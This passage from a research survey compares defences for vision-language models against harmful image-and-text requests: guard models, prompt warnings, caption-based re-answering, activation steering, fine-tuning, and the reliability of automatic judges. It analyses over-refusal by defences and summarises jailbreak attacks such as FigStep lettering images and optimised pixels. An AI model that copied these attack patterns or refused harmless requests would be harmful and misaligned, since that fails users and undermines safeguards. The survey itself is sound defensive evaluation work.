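| Llama Guard 4 | 38.25% | 59.57% | 90.80% | 41.92% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion parameters | 35.74% | 72.60% | 89.60% | 38.92% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 26.20% | 99.96% | 92.40% | 18.56% |
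| JudiAct | 25.30% | 67.25% | 81.20% | 43.71% |

JudiAct cuts the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 40.78% to 25.30%. About one harmful request in four still gets a harmful answer with the guard in place, which is more than 60% of the unguarded model's failure rate. Some of these answers may be no worse than advice without a disclaimer. The average also includes versions of the requests with no image, so it doesn't measure visual safety alone.

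JudiAct also makes the VLM less useful on plain text. The VLM answered 96.40% of XSTest's harmless questions without a guard, but only 81.20% with JudiAct checking inputs, the lowest figure in the table. With JudiAct checking outputs instead, the VLM answered 92.40%, but attacks on MM-SafetyBench succeeded 29.64% of the time. On SIUO, where an answer has to be both safe and helpful, all four guards worsened the VLM's results.

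The tradeoff between responding appropriately in dangerous scenes and in safe ones is clearest in MSSBench, which pairs the two. For household instructions, using JudiAct as an input check raised appropriate responses in dangerous scenes from 5.53% to 63.42% but lowered them in safe scenes from 97.63% to 68.95%. With JudiAct as an output check, the rates were 83.95% in dangerous scenes and 36.58% in safe ones. On MSSBench's chat questions, the input check had little effect, raising appropriate responses in dangerous scenes only from 29.33% to 30.50%.

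Another Qwen model judged most of these answers. It agreed with human reviewers on 80 to 92% of a sample from three of the visual tests, but the sample didn't include MM-SafetyBench.

### Do guards learn shortcuts too?

Guards learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up spurious cues just as a fine-tuned VLM can. For example, Feng and colleagues found that a refusal phrase can make a text guard pass a harmful answer. ProGuard could have picked up a different cue from its training data, where the unsafe requests with images came from BeaverTails-V and the safe examples came largely from a collection of captioned pictures used to train LLaVA. A guard could do well on such data by telling the two collections apart. Nobody has shown that ProGuard does this, but its high score on BeaverTails-V can't rule it out.

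GuardReasoner-Omni's scores look more doubtful. Its 99.96% on VLSBench is less impressive because VLSBench was in its training data and contains only unsafe items. On JudiBench, with the four actions reduced to helping or withholding help, its Macro-F1 on requests is 61.41%, well below GuardReasoner-VL's 80.01%, although it beat GuardReasoner-VL on its own image tests. It may have learned what those test sets look like, or it may be much stricter, which would also explain its poor result on SIUO.

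He and colleagues tried to train one shortcut away, namely general caution. Take two related cases, one risky and one not. Let $u$ be the sum of the log-probabilities that the guard gives to the two correct labels, and $w$ the same sum with the labels swapped between the cases. Part of the training loss is then

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,w - u}\right).$$

If the guard rates both cases as riskier by the same amount, $u$ and $w$ rise together and the loss stays the same. The loss falls only if the guard distinguishes between the cases. The idea is sound, but the measured gain was small. Macro-F1 on combined risk rose from 49.23% to 50.52%.

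JudiBench includes controlled pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, and on these JudiAct follows written rules well. When a changed rule should change the action, it got both cases right in 83% of 24 pairs, compared with 17% for the backbone. When only the order or numbering of the rules changed, it was right in 89%, so it evidently responds to the content of the rules rather than their position.

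JudiAct does much worse when the change is in how the picture and the request fit together. It chose both actions correctly in 83 of 170 such pairs, the same as the untrained backbone, and a guard that allowed everything would have got 81. JudiAct got 31 of the 89 pairs that needed some intervention, while the backbone got 6. But it lost that gain on the 81 pairs where both cases were harmless, getting 52 right against the backbone's 77. Most of those mistakes were needless warnings, and it withheld help in only 3 of 119 harmless cases.

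JudiAct chose all four actions correctly in 20 of the 60 crossed groups where the risk depends on the combination of picture and request. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B, with no guard training, did so in 22, partly because it allows almost everything in groups where "allow" is usually right. JudiAct has largely lost that tendency, but its actions don't yet track the combination much better.

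## What can be changed inside the model while it answers?

In-process defences try to make the VLM itself refuse harmful requests. Most do this by restoring the effect of its text-based safety training, which images tend to weaken. A guard model does not change the VLM's behaviour, so a harmful request that gets past the guard is as likely to succeed as it would be without one.

### Adding a warning to the prompt

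AdaShield puts a defensive instruction in front of the user's question. If $Q$ is the question and $P$ the instruction, the model receives the original image together with

$$\hat Q = P \oplus Q,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The instruction tells the model to check the image and the question for unsafe intent, refuse if it finds any, and otherwise answer normally.

*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes two versions. The static version always uses the same handwritten instruction. In the adaptive version, a separate language model repeatedly rewrites that instruction, using a small set of malicious questions, to produce a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack. The system then retrieves the most suitable one for each input. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can also leave the instruction out if the input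 looks harmless.

In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison on six older models, the static version cut the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 22.2% to 3.5%, and the adaptive version cut it to 2.0%. But the warning also makes models refuse some harmless requests. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) tested AdaShield on MM-Vet, a general test of 218 harmless questions about images. With the static version, MiniGPT-4 refused 19% of them and a LLaVA model refused 30%. The adaptive version lowered these rates only to 13% and 28%. Both models refused less than 4% with ECSO instead, so most of these refusals must come from the warning.

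To find the reason, Zou and colleagues compared the model's activations on the same inputs with and without AdaShield's instruction. In most layers, the instruction moved both harmful and harmless inputs towards the unsafe side. In effect, it makes the model more likely to treat any input as unsafe.

A written warning also does little against images whose pixels an attacker has optimised. Tang and colleagues tested a similar method called Self-Reminder on LLaVA-1.5. It cut the attack success rate on SPA-VL from 45.6% to 9.8%, but only from 86.6% to 85.2% on optimised images.

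### Answering again without the picture

ECSO, the four-step method from *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, doesn't rely on the model to refuse while it is processing the image.

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model reads the request and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it.
3. If not, the model writes a caption of the image, with the user's question in the prompt so that the caption covers the relevant details.
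4. The model answers the question again from the caption alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

In one example, the image contains a written instruction to hack into a bank account, and the user asks how to perform the activity. The model first complies, then judges its answer harmful. Once a caption turns the lettering into ordinary text, the model refuses.

The second step relies on models often being better at judging whether an answer is safe than at withholding an unsafe one. LLaVA-1.5 correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, and including the image made little difference.

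On eight scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's harmlessness rate by 42.2 points to 90.3% for images of lettering, and by 37.6 points to 86.4% for pictures with lettering. The starting averages printed in the paper are too low; its rows give about 48% and 49%. With text-only questions and no defence, the rate was 81.9%, so ECSO exceeded the text-only safety it is meant to restore. The paper attributes this to the instruction in ECSO's last step, so some of the gain comes from a warning, as in AdaShield.

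Removing the image does contribute, though. When the model received both the caption and the image in the last step, its harmlessness rate on VLSafe fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench, which makes sense because the harmful content in that benchmark is in the image.

A false alarm does less harm under ECSO than under a method that simply refuses, because the user still gets an answer from the caption. False alarms were rare, at 0 to 4.6% on three general tests. But Zou and colleagues report that ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 25.4. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which ECSO flagged only one of MM-Vet's 218 questions (0.46%). To lower the score by five points, at least eleven answers would have to go from full marks to zero. Zou and colleagues probably ran ECSO differently or got many more false alarms.

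ECSO fails if the model doesn't notice that its first answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench only from about 47% to 43% for MiniGPT-4 and from 41% to 35% for LLaVA. They were comparing ECSO with their own defence, and half of their measure counts refusal phrases, so a harmless second answer that doesn't refuse can still count as a successful attack. Even so, these reductions are far smaller than those in the original paper. ECSO also took more than 15 seconds per request, compared with about 5 seconds for the unprotected model or AdaShield.

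### Correcting the activations with a caption

Replacing an image with a caption loses details such as colour and layout. Zou and colleagues' ShiftDC keeps the image and uses a caption only to correct the model's activations.

The method needs a safety direction, computed once from text inputs as the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. This vector, $s$, points towards "safe", the opposite way from Zhang and colleagues' refusal direction. For each new request, the model first writes a caption. It then processes the request with the caption in place of the image, which gives the last token's activation $x_{\text{text}}$ at a given layer. Processing the original request gives $x_{\text{image}}$. The difference is the representation shift,

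$$m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{text}} .$$

ShiftDC removes the part of $m$ that lies along the safety direction and passes the result to the later layers:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s .$$

The invented coordinates from the earlier example show the effect. Harmless text requests averaged $(1, 2)$ and harmful ones $(7, 10)$, so $s = (-6, -8)$. Suppose the captioned version of a harmful request lies at $(8, 9)$ and the image version at $(8, 0)$. Then $m = (0, -9)$, $m \cdot s = 72$ and $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 100$. The part of the shift along $s$ is $0.72 \times (-6, -8) = (-4.32, -5.76)$, and subtracting it gives

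$$\hat x = (8, 0) - (-4.32, -5.76) = (12.32, 5.76) .$$

The image version was at $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times (-2) = 2.6$ along the safety direction, measured from the harmless average towards refusal. The corrected version is at $0.6 \times 11.32 + 0.8 \times 3.76 = 9.8$, the same as the captioned version and well past the text boundary of 6. The rest of the shift, $(4.32, -3.24)$, is at right angles to the safety direction, so the correction leaves it in place and the model keeps the other information from the image.

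The values match at 9.8 because multiplying the formula by $s$ gives $\hat x \cdot s = x_{\text{text}} \cdot s$ for any input. ShiftDC therefore takes a request's position on the safety direction entirely from the caption and everything else from the image. A harmless caption keeps a harmless request on the harmless side, so ShiftDC doesn't push such requests towards refusal as AdaShield does. However, the correction misses any hazard that the caption leaves out.

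On FigStep, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, compared with 9.7% for ECSO and 12.4% for AdaShield. LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score barely changed (30.5 to 30.4). On three harmless data sets, the share of requests misjudged as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 points for each of four models. ShiftDC needs a caption and one extra pass through the model for each request, and it took less time than ECSO.

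### Other ways to shift the activations

CMRM does without a caption. Liu and colleagues rearrange their formula for the side effect of a meaningless image to recover the ideal activation, $h^*$:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c) .$$

Here $h_o$ is the activation for the original request with its image, $h_t$ for the question alone, and $h_c$ for the question with the meaningless image, while $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A later formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would add the shift a second time instead of removing it. One version computes the difference separately for each request. The other uses the main direction of these differences across a data set, which takes less computation per request because the developer can compute it in advance.

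CMRM removes the whole estimated shift, not just the part along a safety direction. The per-request version cut LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, but also lowered its score on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, from 68.0 to 66.1. The correction had to cover nearly every layer. In one test of the data-set version, the unsafe rate was 4.32% when the researchers corrected all 32 layers and 16.94% when they corrected only layers 5 to 24. Values of $\alpha$ well above 1 made the model malfunction.

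In both of the CMRM paper's safety tests, the harmful content is in the text. Moving the activation towards its text-only position is enough in these tests, because the text alone would have triggered a refusal. If the harm is in the image, the text-only version is harmless, and CMRM has no equivalent of ShiftDC's caption to describe the image in words. The results therefore show that CMRM can undo the side effect of adding an image, but not that it helps a model recognise a harmful image.

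*VLM-GUARD* (2025) describes a method that takes its safety direction from the language backbone and intervenes only when a request's activation points to the harmful side. This check depends on a signal that images tend to weaken. The method still cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 72% to 6% on 100 harmful instructions that need both picture and text. However, a written reminder cut the rate to 10%, a difference of four instructions.

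ASTRA derives its steering directions from attacks instead of from harmful and harmless text. According to *Steering Away from Harm* (2024), it finds directions in the activations that correspond to adversarial features and adaptively steers the model away from them. It should therefore work best against optimised images, and Tang and colleagues found that it does. On LLaVA-1.5, ASTRA cut the success rate of one such attack from 86.6% to 3.4%, but the rate on SPA-VL's ordinary harmful questions fell only from 45.6% to 30.9%. Average scores can hide serious damage to a particular skill. The overall MM-Vet score hardly changed, but the mathematics score fell from 7.7 to 0, and for Qwen2-VL it fell from 49.2 to 30.4.

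### Steering the answer with a score

Other methods change the answer instead of the activations. ETA, short for "evaluating then aligning", first uses CLIP to check the image for unsafe content and a reward model to score the answer. If the evaluation finds a problem, ETA generates a new answer that begins with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant". The reward model takes only text as input, so it could give a good score to an answer that is dangerous only because of what the image shows.

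ETA lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's share of unsafe responses from 66.4% to 20.8% on a version of FigStep that adds a suffix to the text. On the plain version, ETA lowered the share from 61.6% to 22.6%, but ECSO did better, at 15.0%.

Immune applies a score at a finer scale. Tang and colleagues describe it as using reward models to align a VLM with human preferences while it runs. A simple way to do this is to multiply the probability of each possible next token, $p(v)$, by a factor that depends on its safety score, $r(v)$:

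$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\, e^{\lambda r(v)} .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the safety scores change the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "First" a probability of 0.6, "Sorry" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.3, with safety scores of −2, 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the new probabilities are about 0.12, 0.42 and 0.46, so "Sorry" is more than three times as likely as "First". Scoring is difficult because the score has to predict from a few words whether the finished answer will be harmful. For example, an answer can open with "First" and go on to explain how to report a crime.

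### A reminder in the middle of the answer

SafetyReminder, a method by Tang and colleagues, checks for safety once there is more text to judge and repeats the check as the model writes. They added the repeated checks because they had found that harmful and harmless inputs become harder to tell apart midway through an answer.

The reminder is a "soft prompt", four learned vectors that take the place of word vectors but don't correspond to actual words. After every 16 tokens, the system temporarily adds these vectors to the end of the text. A small classifier then uses the model's last activation to estimate the probability that the text is harmful. If this estimate is above 0.8, the vectors stay and lead the model to refuse. Otherwise the system removes them and the answer continues.

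To learn the four vectors, Tang and colleagues used 512 examples that each contain the beginning of an answer. If the beginning is harmful, the target is a refusal. If it is harmless, the target is the rest of the original answer. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}},$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}$ rewards the target text, $L_{\text{cls}}$ rewards activations that the classifier can label correctly, and $\lambda$ is a weight of 0.05. The harmful beginnings teach the kind of recovery that ordinary safety training mostly leaves out.

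The average attack success rate across three sets of harmful requests and three optimised attacks fell from 76.1% to 5.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate on MM-Vet rose from 2.3% to 3.7%.

Tang and colleagues say that the reminder reactivates the model's "safety awareness", but their ablation suggests that it works mainly because the vectors are trained to make the model refuse midway. On four of the tests, LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate was 78.4% without a defence. Training the vectors only to make harm in the model's activations recognisable to the classifier lowered the rate only to 74.7%, while training them only to produce the target text lowered it to 19.7%. Using both losses lowered it to 6.2%.

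SafetyReminder can also act late. In the paper's illustration, the model has already begun to comply when the refusal starts, so users would see the start of that answer if the operator displays each word as the model produces it. None of the attacks in the paper targets the classifier or the four vectors, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

### Hiding parts of the picture

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses in ETA. CLIP's scores for safe and unsafe images overlap, especially when a small hazard appears in a busy scene. ETA's opening phrase also loses influence as the input passes through the layers, so a model may begin with a refusal, write "However" and then comply.

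GuardAlign first cuts the image into patches and compares each one with phrases that describe unsafe content. The cost of matching patch $m$ with phrase $n$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, so close matches are cheap. A technique called optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match all the patches with all the phrases:

$$d = \min_{T} \sum_{m,n} T_{mn}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(x^m, z^n)\bigr).$$

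Here $x^m$ and $z^n$ are the vectors for the patch and the phrase, and $T_{mn}$ is the amount of weight the match moves between them. Each patch and each phrase has a fixed total weight. (Zhu and colleagues' formula gives less weight to patches that CLIP classifies confidently, although they write that these patches get more.) The system blacks out the patches whose share of the cost is below a threshold and gives the VLM the masked image. It also adds a safety phrase to the prompt and, in the middle layers, strengthens the attention from the user's words to that phrase.

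The paper speaks of six models, but its table lists seven. These are the shares of unsafe responses on SPA-VL's harm test.

| Model | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 46.04% | 23.40% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 40.75% | 15.47% | 15.09% | 11.36% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0 | 46.79% | 28.68% | 16.98% | 12.58% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 27.55% | 19.62% | 13.96% | 8.26% |
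| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.02% | 17.69% | 11.32% | 8.92% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 15.85% | 13.56% | 6.79% | 5.21% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 7.17% | 6.58% | 2.64% | 1.25% |

GuardAlign also had the lowest rate for every model on MM-SafetyBench, both versions of FigStep and a set of optimised attacks. None of its percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of the test's 265 questions, so they may be averages over several runs. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 39%" on SPA-VL is a relative one, from ETA's 16.98% to GuardAlign's 10.31%.

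GuardAlign is also much faster than ETA. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 took 37 minutes to complete the SPA-VL test without a defence, 42 minutes with GuardAlign and two and a half hours with ETA.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the masking. The safety phrase with stronger attention lowered the unsafe rate from 46.04% to 32.12%, and adding the mask lowered it further to 10.31%. The paper doesn't report results for the mask alone or for the phrase without the extra attention.

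Blacking out a hazard could be the wrong response to an honest question, such as the earlier request for directions to an elevator during a fire. There is also nothing to black out if each part of the scene is harmless and the danger comes from combining the picture with the request. GuardAlign's safety tests consist of harmful requests and attacks, so they don't cover the first case and provide little evidence about the second. Its scores on general image tests rose slightly, but the questions in those tests rarely depend on seeing a hazard.

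### When there is little to reactivate

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* acknowledges that ECSO relies heavily on the backbone's ability to recognise and decline unsafe requests. Its main results leave out five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios because even text-only models did badly on them. Zou and colleagues included all 13, so their results show what happens where the backbone is weak.

The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5. The first column averages the eight scenarios listed individually. The second is calculated from the overall average, assuming every scenario counts equally.

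| Input and defence | Eight scenarios | Other five | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no defence | 22.5% | 92.0% | 49.2% |
| Picture with lettering, no defence | 53.3% | 98.1% | 70.5% |
| Picture with lettering, ECSO | 18.8% | 96.8% | 48.8% |
| Picture with lettering, AdaShield | 13.1% | 98.1% | 45.8% |
| Picture with lettering, ShiftDC | 10.3% | 96.9% | 43.6% |

All three defences work well on the eight scenarios that the backbone often refuses as text, but hardly at all on the other five (political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice). The second column overstates the harm, because the refusal-phrase rule also counts careful answers with a disclaimer as successful attacks. But it still shows that these methods don't make the model refuse requests that the backbone never learned to refuse.

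AdaShield is the surprising case because it uses a direct instruction to refuse. In Wang and colleagues' test, it reduced LLaVA's attack success rate to below 1% across all 13 scenarios, but the model also refused more than a quarter of harmless questions. The two studies must have used quite different settings, so AdaShield's results depend heavily on how an operator sets it up.

Methods with a learned or external component should depend less on the backbone. SafetyReminder trains its vectors to produce refusals, and GuardAlign uses CLIP to find the hazard. But even with GuardAlign, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 gives unsafe answers to 10.31% of SPA-VL's questions, more than Llama 3.2 Vision does with no defence.

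An operator's access to the model also limits which defenses it can use. AdaShield and ECSO only require sending prompts and images, so a company that rents a closed model can use them. ShiftDC, CMRM, ASTRA, SafetyReminder and GuardAlign read or change activations or attention, as does the attention boost that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried on SSU-Bench. Only the developer of a closed model can do that.

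## Which works better on the same tests, and at what cost?

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of runtime guardrails with safety fine-tuning while evaluating MMAligner, their method for training a model to place harmful requests inside its refusal boundary. They tested ten runtime defences and five training methods on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision.

### Fifteen defences on four models

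The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests for most of these defences, averaged over the four models. Three of the methods are new here. MLLM-Protector is a guardrail that checks the finished answer and rewrites it if it looks harmful. DREAM combines supervised fine-tuning on a larger safety data set with preference training. The "refuse everything" recipe, adapted from a 2025 paper by Yanbo Wang and others, trains the model to refuse all of 400 requests, 200 harmful and 200 harmless.

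| Refusal rate on harmful requests | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.08% | 36.25% | 42.99% |
| AdaShield (warning in the prompt) | 73.61% | 56.77% | 78.02% |
| MLLM-Protector | 62.05% | 39.02% | 64.26% |
| ECSO (second answer from a caption) | 35.80% | 34.18% | 69.09% |
| Four activation methods | 56–63% | 49–85% | 67–81% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples | 67.26% | 53.72% | 52.70% |
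| DREAM | 91.94% | 96.06% | 87.18% |
| Refuse everything | 100.00% | 99.50% | 99.43% |
| MMAligner | 99.81% | 99.96% | 98.54% |

The training methods MMAligner and DREAM beat every runtime defence on all three tests. But ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples did worse than the runtime defence AdaShield on all three, so training a safeguard into the model isn't an advantage by itself.

Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MM-SafetyBench, AdaShield got LLaVA-1.5 to refuse 92.62% of the harmful requests but LLaVA-NeXT only 39.38%. With fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 refused 36.66% and LLaVA-NeXT 84.20%. An operator who tested only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about which method works better on the other.

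The fine-tuning row shows results from training on very little data, the same 200 harmful examples used for MMAligner. Zhang and colleagues write that fine-tuning needs nearly ten times as many to reach comparable refusal rates. That is about the size of VLGuard's training set, which would be practical for most developers. Their results table has no row for this larger version, so the comparison shows that MMAligner uses data efficiently, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning can't match its refusal rate.

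The recipe that refuses everything does about as well as MMAligner in this table, because the table includes no harmless requests.

The jailbreak column is less reliable than the others. It covers text templates written to bypass safeguards, FigStep images of text, and persuasive requests, and the percentages are consistent with groups of only 177, 22 and 13 prompts. Each group counts equally towards the average, so one more refusal raises a model's average by 2.6 points in the smallest group but only 0.2 points in the largest.

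### What the protection costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the extra time that each method adds to a request and the time it takes to train.

| | Extra time per request | Training, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| AdaShield | 3.89 ms | 0.44 |
| Self-Reminder (a fixed safety reminder) | 9.29 ms | 0 |
| Immune (safety scores for possible next words) | 80.14 ms | 0 |
| CoCA (stronger effect for a safety instruction) | 306.41 ms | 0 |
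| ECSO | 6,950.46 ms | 0 |
| MLLM-Protector | 8,815.40 ms | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on 200 examples | 0 | 0.2 |
| DREAM | 0 | 6.3 |
| MMAligner | 0 | 0.1 |

Training uses computation once, while a guardrail uses more with every request. MMAligner's training takes six minutes of GPU time. MLLM-Protector adds six minutes of waiting over 41 requests, and Self-Reminder does so over about 39,000. On a busy service, even the fast guardrails eventually use more computation than the training does. Users will notice an extra 7 or 9 seconds per request, but not an extra 4 or 9 milliseconds.

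The paper says AdaShield and Self-Reminder have "considerable inference overhead", but its own measurements contradict this. It gives no times for the four activation methods (CMRM, ShiftDC, ASTRA and SafeVLM, which shifts the activations for images towards those for text).

The defenses also make models worse at ordinary tasks. MMAligner lowered the average score on MMBench by about 1%, training only the projector lowered it by about 10%, and the four activation methods lowered it by 21 to 32%. MLLM-Protector and ECSO reduced performance relatively little, since they step in only when an answer looks harmful. The refuse-everything recipe reduced it severely because it also rejected harmless questions.

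A loss of 21 to 32% would make the activation methods unusable for most purposes. The methods' inventors found far smaller losses, and the difference may come from how Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the methods.

### Rivals rebuilt for the test

In its original tests, CMRM had to be applied at nearly every layer, and strengths well above 1 made the model malfunction. Zhang and colleagues instead applied it at a single layer with a strength of 2.

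Zhang and colleagues' version of ShiftDC differs even more from the original. It omits the caption that the published method uses to correct each request separately, and instead pushes every request in one fixed direction. They then say the activation methods had weak results because a single global direction can't adapt to each input. This criticism is fair for their version of ShiftDC but not for the published one.

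Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested several activation corrections on five open models, at three layers each, in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They had no method of their own to promote. For each request, they scaled every correction to the length of the shift that a harmless image causes. With this scaling, MMBench scores fell by 0.1 points for their version of CMRM and 0.6 for their version of ShiftDC, both within the measurement noise of about 2 points. The large losses in the MMAligner comparison therefore probably come from overly large corrections rather than from correcting activations as such.

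The audit used harmful requests that the models refused as text and measured how much of that refusal each correction restored when an image was present.

| Correction | Average gain in refusal | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 points | 1.4 points |
| ShiftDC-like direction | 25.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Average shift caused by a harmless image | 21.9 points | 0.1 points |
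| CMRM-like direction | 17.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Random direction of the same length | −1.0 points | 0.7 points |

The random direction, used as a control, didn't improve refusal, so the other corrections don't work merely by disturbing the model. The instruction worked best on Qwen2.5-VL, the ShiftDC-like direction on Qwen2-VL, and the average image shift on Mistral's Pixtral. Directions calculated for Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5 were nearly perpendicular and didn't work when swapped between the two models.

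The "CMRM-like" label in this table could mislead. That direction is the difference between refused and answered text requests, while CMRM as originally described removes something close to the average image shift. The instruction to ignore the image lowered MMBench scores by only 1.4 points. A model that followed it should fail most of MMBench, so the models seem to have mostly kept using the image.

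ECSO's results in the MMAligner comparison look wrong. On VLGuard, the average share of harmless answers fell from 97.40% without a defence to 45.26% with ECSO. ECSO replaces an answer only if the model has judged it harmful, so a drop this large would require it to replace hundreds of harmless answers with harmful ones. The comparison's rebuilt version of ECSO leaves the user's question out of the captioning prompt, which could make the replacement answer less relevant but is unlikely to make it more harmful. A mistake in the code or the scoring seems more likely to explain the drop.

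The methods may have been tested on different requests. On VLGuard, the refusal rates for undefended models, AdaShield and ordinary fine-tuning are consistent with a test set of 558 requests, while those for CMRM, ShiftDC, ASTRA and ECSO are consistent with a set of 1,000. If the sets did differ, CMRM's 85% refusal rate and fine-tuning's 54% aren't directly comparable. Self-Reminder's rates on MM-SafetyBench are likewise consistent with 200 requests, rather than the 772 that Zhang and colleagues describe.

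### Refused is not the same as harmless

Without any defence, LLaVA-1.5 refused 8.42% of VLGuard's harmful requests, yet the harmlessness judge rated 94.80% of its answers harmless. The refusal rate makes the model look far less safe than the harmlessness ratings do.

Some of the difference is real, because a model can misread the request or give advice too vague to help anyone. But the refusal judge was told that an answer isn't a refusal if it directly delivers what the user asked for. By that standard, LLaVA-1.5 delivered the requested content more than 90% of the time, yet the other judge found the content harmless nearly always, so at least one of the judges must often have been wrong.

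Chen and colleagues' results on the same model and test set make the second account look doubtful. Their judge classified about 6% of LLaVA-1.5's answers as refusals, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure, but 64.25% as successful attacks. The two teams disagree almost completely about how much harm the model does when it doesn't refuse. Chen and colleagues' figure for successful attacks is probably too high, since their judge didn't check for harm.

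The choice of measure also changes which defence wins.

| Average on MM-SafetyBench | Refusal rate | Harmlessness rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.08% | 77.43% |
| MLLM-Protector | 62.05% | 98.32% |
| AdaShield | 73.61% | 97.93% |
| ShiftDC, as rebuilt | 62.99% | 92.26% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 examples | 67.26% | 88.67% |
| DREAM | 91.94% | 94.56% |
| MMAligner | 99.81% | 99.97% |

DREAM's refusal rate is 30 points higher than MLLM-Protector's, but its harmlessness score is nearly 4 points lower. MLLM-Protector rewrites harmful answers into harmless ones, which don't have to include a refusal, so refusal rates understate how well this kind of guardrail works. MMAligner beats every runtime defence on both measures, but its lead over MLLM-Protector is 38 points on refusals and less than 2 on harmlessness.

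The harmlessness judge was Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model, so it couldn't be fairly tested as a defence. If it blocked every answer it rated harmful and then graded the rest, it would always score 100%. The ten runtime defences don't include any other dedicated guard model that screens requests, such as GuardReasoner-VL, so this comparison provides little evidence about that kind of guardrail.

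### How far to trust the judges

Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful overstates the danger. The first version of Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models used that rule, while the second also required the answer to be harmful. Gemma 3's attack success rate fell from 68.7% in the first version to 33.7% in the second. Across the four Gemma generations, the looser rule gave success rates two to three times as high, and 6 to 16 times as high when attacks made for one generation were tried on another. Both rules ranked the generations in the same order.

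The stricter rule depends on a judge that can recognise harm, which is harder than recognising a refusal. Mitra had a larger model recheck 52 answers. The two judges agreed on refusals in 96.2% of cases, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the smaller one had labelled harmful. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.15 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure understates the agreement because Mitra selected answers that had scored high for harm, so chance agreement was already high.

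Yin and colleagues found an even larger effect when they used a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals. The measured refusal rate of undefended models given images rose from 11–32% to 81–95%, and the average gain from removing the image shift fell from 41 points to 8. Removing the shift still beat the random control in most settings, but it seems to protect a nearly defenceless model when refusals are identified by the phrase list, and to improve an already fairly safe one when they are identified by the language model.

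In *MMJ-Bench*, a 2024 comparison of attacks and defences, which attack looked strongest depended on the model used to judge the responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hades, an attack that combines a harmful picture, lettering and altered pixels, ranked first with an average success rate of 54.1%. With a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Hades scored only 26.4%, and an attack using optimised images ranked first at 42.1%. Models often respond to a harmful picture by describing it. GPT-4 tended to count these descriptions as harmful, whereas the classifier measured whether the response answered the request.

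*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most thorough check on automatic judges, compares them with human labels for 6,642 answers from four text models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, some judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to plainly worded harmful requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers.

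Those accuracies don't apply to answers in general, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. But flagged answers are exactly what an attack success rate counts, and people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 harmless, about 78%. (The paper prints this percentage and its counterpart the wrong way round.)

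False alarms matter most when an attacker gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 independent tries have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, compared several attacks and found that one that samples many slightly altered requests had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. A panel of judges didn't fix the problem, because the judges often agreed on the wrong verdict.

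The study covers text only and tests no defences. Defences could make judges less reliable, because they change how answers are written. A judge might be reliable on an undefended model's fluent instructions but unreliable on the half-refusals or garbled text that a defence produces. The measured difference between the two would then reflect the judge's errors as well as the defence's effect.

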